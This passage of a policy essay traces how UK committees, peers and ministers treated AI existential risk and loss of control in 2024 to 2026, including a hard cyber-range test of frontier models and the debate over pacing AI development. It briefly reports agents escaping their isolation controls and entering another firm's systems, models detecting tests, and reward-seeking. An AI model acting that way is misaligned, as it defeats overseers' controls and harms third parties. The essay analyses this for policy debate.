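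The election affected the Commons committee's timetable but cannot have affected the Lords committee, which reported well before Rishi Sunak called it. In its press notice *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described its report as the last of the 2019–24 Parliament. Haste might be why MPs gave no argument for their judgement of "low". But the Lords committee, which had no such deadline, also wrote seven paragraphs on existential risk.

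Party loyalty is unlikely to explain the difference either. The five MPs who agreed the Commons report were all Conservatives, and they accepted a Conservative Government's estimate. The Lords committee's thirteen members included Labour and Liberal Democrat peers, independent crossbenchers and the Bishop of Leeds. This more varied group was more dismissive of the existential risk and criticised ministers for worrying too much about AI safety.

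The members' usual work may have influenced their priorities. Their committee was responsible for the creative industries, and they wrote roughly thirty paragraphs on copyright. This could plausibly explain why they wanted attention on present harms, though none of them gave this as a reason.

The evidence about the committee's adviser, Wooldridge, is firmer. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a Labour member, told the House of Lords that Wooldridge had urged the committee at the outset to acknowledge the negatives but focus on the positives. Griffiths, who was worried by some of the science, said he "expressed a dissentient view at that time". His account shows that Wooldridge encouraged optimism, but not that he changed the findings. The committee described Wooldridge's role as mainly technical.

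### The Lords debate of November 2024

Labour had been in power for four months when peers debated the report. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who was not on the committee, made the most sustained criticism of its findings on existential risk. He accepted that international regulation might reduce misuse, but he mainly feared that people would lose control of AI itself, and he saw no obvious answer to that.

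Strasburger objected that the Lords committee had given existential risk seven paragraphs out of 259, which suggested to him that it had not taken the subject very seriously. The Commons committee gave it only a slightly larger share, seven of 211. Paragraph counts are a weak test, however. The Lords committee also wrote 13 paragraphs on catastrophic risk, and the proposals in them would do more to prevent loss of control than anything in the seven on existential risk.

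He made a stronger objection to the three-year forecast, which he said was "not very reassuring for those of us who hope to live longer". He left out the committee's ten-year forecast, but including it would not have removed his objection. If there were no danger of extinction for ten years and a 1% chance of it every year after that, both of the committee's forecasts would be right, yet the chance of extinction within 50 years would be about 33%.

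Strasburger also quoted the committee's hope that "concerns about existential risk will decline", and said he was not happy to rely on hope. The wording is also odd, because concern can fall while the danger stays the same. He recalled asking Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently won a Nobel prize, whether there was any good news. After some thought, Hinton replied, "It's a good time to be 76".

He took his positive argument from Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had compared preparing for potentially devastating events to insuring a house against fire. The comparison is a good reason to spend something on preparing for an improbable disaster. But a government can't use it to decide how much to spend, because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down and nobody has comparable figures for AI.

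Lord Knight of Weymouth, who had joined the committee after it finished the report, praised it but said AI could pose an extinction risk. He agreed the danger was not imminent but still wanted rules to deal with it. Griffiths welcomed Strasburger's speech and urged the House to listen to people like Hinton. Even Camrose, by then in opposition, called their contributions "a very good corrective". Most of the other speakers were more interested in copyright, computing power and economic growth.

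Strasburger had asked what the Government was doing about the risk that AI would escape control and wipe out humanity. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that experts "hotly debated" the question. He quoted Yann LeCun, who thought such fears "preposterously ridiculous", and Hinton, who wanted to confront the danger. He cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as holding a balanced view between them. Yet Hassabis had signed the extinction statement of May 2023, so Vallance's middle position was nearer to Strasburger's than he made it sound.

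In practical terms, Vallance answered that a central team of policymakers and AI experts would monitor and prepare for risks. In the long term, he said, this had to include whether "autonomous harm" would emerge. The March 2023 White Paper had included much the same promise. Vallance also promised binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models. But on the Lords committee's proposal for mandatory safety tests, he said that the existing voluntary model was "the correct one". He told the House of Lords that the AI Safety Institute had by then tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before release. This was better access than the Commons committee had feared in May.

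Stowell spoke last and denied that her committee had failed to take risk seriously. She explained its judgement by pointing to the power struggle between technology companies. Her reply answered the suggestion that members had been careless, but not Strasburger's argument, which would be just as strong if every company acted selfishly.

She had said in her opening speech that models were becoming better at working autonomously, and that AI "will increasingly be able to direct itself". Russell had described similar abilities as missing when he gave evidence to her committee. She used these developments to argue for better warning signs of catastrophe, but did not reconsider the verdict on existential risk. Her closing advice was to be "driven by the opportunities mitigating the risks as we go along". Governments have handled most new technologies this way, but the approach depends on having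 time to correct mistakes, and Strasburger had told the House that with existential risks "we do not get a second chance".

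## The Government's reply and the committee's condition for reopening the question, 2025 and 2026

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had endorsed the Conservative Government's assessment, but Labour won the general election of July 2024 and the new Government replied to the final report. The committee, by then chaired by the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, published the reply (HC 591) on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report.

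Ministers responded to all 62 recommendations, according to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. The committee had asked the next Government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments failed. Ministers went further, saying they intended to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. They would publish a consultation "shortly", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), a note for technology lawyers, and Whittaker expected it that spring. Existing regulators would continue to handle most other uses of AI.

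Ministers also promised to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in an Act of Parliament, to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. Such an Act would make the institute harder to abolish but would not oblige any company to let it test a model. The committee had asked which models the institute had been unable to examine, and why. Ministers answered that many of the details were too commercially sensitive to publish, so MPs still could not check whether the companies were keeping the promises they made at Bletchley.

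The reply seems to have added little on existential risk. Whittaker went through the challenges that ministers addressed, from bias testing to the labour market, but neither Whittaker nor SCL mentioned extinction or the national security apparatus, which the committee had wanted to take charge of the risk. This is only weak evidence that ministers were silent, because short summaries leave things out. Both lawyers' notes did mention the Central AI Risk Function, the monitoring team first proposed in the White Paper. Ministers had set it up inside the science department to work with the institute and help other departments make AI risks less likely and less harmful. A civilian team was therefore responsible for monitoring the danger, whatever part the security agencies played in private.

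Three days later the Prime Minister called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" in the foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

### The law that did not come

In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, complained in a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 that this had muddled "two distinct concepts", according to Hansard (2026). Security usually means protection against people who intend harm, while safety also covers a system that goes wrong by itself. The Commons committee had blurred the same distinction in 2023. The institute continued to work on loss of control under its new name. Lord Leong, replying for the Government, told peers that the institute would distribute up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI controllable, and that it had tested more than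 30 frontier models.

By the time of that debate the promised law was overdue. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, said that ministers had been supposed to introduce it in the current session of Parliament and had left companies "in a state of flux". Leong said the Government believed that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong answered that ministers were still working out whether to regulate infrastructure, data, models or uses, and that he personally doubted one Bill could cover everything. He was treating the question as open, although ministers had said in HC 591, a year earlier, that they had chosen to regulate the developers of the most powerful models.

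Ministers sounded more willing to act by the autumn. In September a spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework would "always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Breese (2026) reported in October that the Government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. That month ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

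The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, then asked for much more in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. Its remit by then included innovation and science, but none of its eleven members had been among the five MPs who agreed the final report of 2024. The committee wrote that the most capable models were "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks" and identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards.

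Several of these correspond to weaknesses in the 2024 report. The new committee wanted someone to define the harms and the acceptable level of risk, which its predecessor had not done when it called extinction improbable. It listed a lack of statutory powers to gain access to models, nearly two years after ministers had promised to put the institute on a legal footing, and the absence of a "power to stop", which the Lords committee had recommended in February 2024 but the Commons committee had not. It also wanted controls on how companies train models and use them internally. These would apply before a model's release, and by Cohen's argument, waiting until release could be too late.

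The Government responded quickly, but not with a formal reply. On 2 December Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) described ministers' plan to seek common standards through the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027 before introducing a dedicated law at home. Four days later Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). The interview followed a week of warnings from MI6 and the Prime Minister.

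Reynolds rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of frontier models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that most frontier development took place in the United States and China, which limited what a British law could achieve, and that companies might withhold their newest models from a country that imposed its own rules. Losing access to those models would harm Britain, partly because British organisations need them to find weaknesses in their own networks before attackers do. But these are objections to Britain acting alone, and they would apply whether the danger was trivial or severe.

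It also fits awkwardly with the October clause, which would let ministers test foreign companies' products. The two positions are compatible if ministers want the option of inspecting a particular company without requiring every developer to submit to tests. A minister would then decide which models to examine, knowing that the company might leave in response.

### Finding a judge

In paragraph 211 of its final report, the committee said governments should discuss existential risk internationally if its "acuteness" was "judged to have increased", but did not specify who should judge this or how to measure it. During 2025 and 2026, several people and institutions were in a position to make that judgement.

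The security agencies were the obvious choice, since the committee had made existential risk mainly their job. Late in 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned publicly of potential future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He was describing loss of control, and he was the kind of official the committee had in mind. He did not say how likely it was or whether it had become more likely since 2024. Leong told the Lords that the warning was about responsibility and had nothing to do with "panic or science fiction scenarios".

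The minister Dan Jarvis confirmed in February 2026 that the science department's own risk register also covers loss of control. Officials do not publish the estimate in that register, so they could have raised it without anyone outside government knowing.

A third possibility was the *International AI Safety Report*, the full version of the study the committee had quoted in May 2024. Kyle (2025), then the Science Secretary, sent it to Onwurah on 29 January 2025, and the UK government continued to provide its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio and the other contributors again found experts divided over how likely loss of control was. In a second edition, published in February 2026, they wrote that current systems lacked the abilities to pose such a risk but were improving in relevant areas, including working autonomously. They also reported that models had become more likely to recognise when they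 were being tested.

This is careful evidence of a change, and it came from scientists who do not sell AI models. But the contributors were summarising research for governments and did not say that the chance of extinction had risen. Their second edition also predates the models that the institute tested later in the year.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative who had called the January 2026 debate, asked the Government to recognise publicly that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, threatened humanity with extinction; to prevent anyone from developing it in the UK; and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He thought there might be five years in which to act. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, feared there was less time. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, wanted a prohibition until people knew how to control such systems, and asked whether data centres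 should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

The speeches were not entirely independent. Fairfax said that ControlAI, an organisation working on the subject, had helped him prepare, and Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, thanked its advisers for their briefings. Some peers dissented. Baroness Bennett, a Green, began from "a position of some scepticism" about human-level AI and said that a growing number of experts doubted whether language models could ever lead to it without some kind of physical body. She was more worried about what would happen to a country dependent on AI when the electricity failed. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, expected people to lose control through badly designed institutions in which nobody was responsible, rather than because AI suddenly became clever.

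Leong said that some experts thought artificial general intelligence was possible by 2030, and that the Government was preparing for the possibility of rapid progress. He did not mention extinction or respond to the request for a prohibition. He had little time and offered to write to peers whose questions he had missed, but during the debate the Government did not say whether it thought the risk had grown.

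### The institute's hardest test

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published the strongest public evidence so far on one of the abilities that loss of control would require. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks. In April Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete one of the institute's earlier ranges, which simulated an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy, the new range, was much harder. The institute spent five months designing and building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and left no deliberate way in.

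Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired or built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

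Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching the network. An ordinary customer using the public version therefore could not expect the same results.

For loss of control, the test's lack of a security team matters more than its lack of safeguards. A system that could break into networks unaided would find it easier to copy itself onto computers its operators could not reach. But Cohen's argument depends on a system that can keep control while people try to take it back, and nobody tried to do that in this test. The models were also following the testers' instructions, so the result is no evidence that either would want to use its hacking ability against its developer.

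In 2024 the committee feared that companies were refusing to let the institute test unreleased models, but the institute examined GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the launch. OpenAI then released the model, which it had itself rated "Critical", with safeguards, and the institute published its findings about two weeks later. The institute had obtained the early access that the committee wanted, but it still had no power to delay a release. It may not have wanted to delay this one, since the safeguards may have been adequate.

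### Why more capability need not mean more risk

A result like this does not by itself prove that the committee's condition has been met. Suppose extinction through loss of control requires three things: a system able to take control, a tendency in that system to try, and a failure by people to stop it. If the chances of these are 10%, 20% and 10%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction is 0.2% (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1).

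If better models raise the first figure to 50% and nothing else changes, the chance of extinction rises to 1%. If developers also learn to halve each of the other two figures, the chance is 0.25%, hardly more than before the models improved. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the chance of extinction depends on motives and safeguards as well as ability. A hacking test provides information only about ability.

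The experiments on reward-seeking in o3 give some cause for concern about the second factor, because the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Nobody has a good measure of the third. Stronger models can also help defenders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, predicted that well-designed AI would be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which supplies such tools, but the point does not depend on who makes it.

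Whether the committee's condition has been met depends on what "acuteness" means. If it means how soon extinction could happen, the condition has probably been met. In May 2024 the reassurance about timing rested on scientists' agreement that existing systems were not capable enough, and the systems of late 2026 are far more capable in some relevant respects. If it means how likely extinction is, the evidence suggests an increase but does not establish one, because no one stated the original probability and the experts still disagree.

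The disagreement is partly about what a probability of extinction means. Fairfax told the Lords that Amodei had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Yet Amodei wrote in November that it was wrong to imagine AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depended on what developers and governments chose to do, and that the right choices could make it very small. On this view, the probability is partly a forecast of human behaviour, so anyone judging whether it has risen must also judge whether companies and ministers will act sensibly.

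### "Independent decisions"

In its 2023 interim report, the committee denied that AI produced "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Members treated these three properties together, but events have now shown that they need to be considered separately. The institute's test provides no evidence about whether the models are sentient, but they plainly made their own decisions about how to reach a goal, since they found routes into the network that nobody had planted.

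An AI agent can pursue a goal that people gave it by means they tried to rule out. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal security tests, the company's agents broke out of the controls meant to isolate them and entered another company's systems, which nobody had told them to target. Members might have replied, correctly, that the testers had still chosen the goal, which would preserve their claim that AI is like other technologies because people instruct it. But instructions also include limits, and the agents did not stay within them.

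Self-improvement has also become a practical concern. One of the five principles Amodei proposed for legislation was a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems without people slowing the process. He presumably thinks this is possible, or he would not have proposed the limit.

### A pause or a slowdown

The committee had also been "unconvinced" in 2023 that a pause in AI development was deliverable. No general pause has happened since, and Amodei agreed in November 2026 that stopping was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits were great, and that he believed AI could be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

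But Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, an option the committee had not considered. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that capabilities were improving too fast for work on preventing risks to keep up. The November essay added an outline for a law. Besides the speed limit, the law would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Governments and companies would also pace the most advanced work together. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily and had delayed some of its own training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

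The delay shows that a leading company can slow down when it decides to. It is much weaker evidence that the industry can, because rivals may use the time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, but approving of a proposal is easier than postponing a product.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the person making the proposal. He accepted that commercial competition was driving companies to take risks, but observed that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not think the industry should be allowed to police itself, and the Commons committee had voiced a similar suspicion of leading firms in 2023. This is a reason for governments to write the rules and choose the evaluators, but it does not count against having rules. Karpf thought regulation could steer the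 technology away from the worst outcomes.

Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI who is more worried than Amodei, objected from the other direction in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He complained that Amodei's essay asserted without argument that good choices could make the risks very small. Amodei defends Anthropic's position near the front of the race by saying that a leading company can raise the others to its safety standards. Mowshowitz thought those standards "woefully inadequate". If they are, the company is accelerating everyone towards superintelligence and getting too little safety in return. He also pointed out that, by Amodei's own account, a company could set an example from second place.

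This is the more serious criticism for anyone concerned with extinction. If ordinary care by competent companies is enough, slowing down gives them time to take it. But if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, a delay of a few months would help only if researchers learned how in that time. If they didn't, Amodei's promise to stop would depend on Anthropic recognising, under commercial pressure, that researchers still didn't know how to control such a system.

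### International talks without a trigger

Governments held two more AI summits after the committee reported, in Paris in February 2025 and in Delhi a year later. The organisers called the first an "Action" summit and the second an "Impact" summit, dropping the word "safety" used at Bletchley. The UK government had said that the *International AI Safety Report* would inform the Paris talks, so delegates had the evidence on loss of control. The UK and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration, and British officials complained that it did not adequately address harder questions about national security.

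Governments held these meetings on a timetable begun at Bletchley, not because the risk had become more acute, so the condition in paragraph 211 did not affect whether they took place. In 2026 the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China, its rival, for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. This is the only recent step that resembles the committee's proposal, though it is smaller and involves only two countries. A hotline could help if an AI system escaped human control, because the system might cross borders before either government understood what was happening.

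In 2024 the Commons committee opposed a global regime as neither realistic nor desirable, but British ministers have since moved towards one, perhaps without intending to. Reynolds says no country can pass an AI law by itself. If so, the only binding protection ministers are offering is the common standards that Business Quarter reported they would seek at the G20. The G20 includes the United States and China, which lead frontier development, so standards agreed there could cover both countries, but either could refuse.
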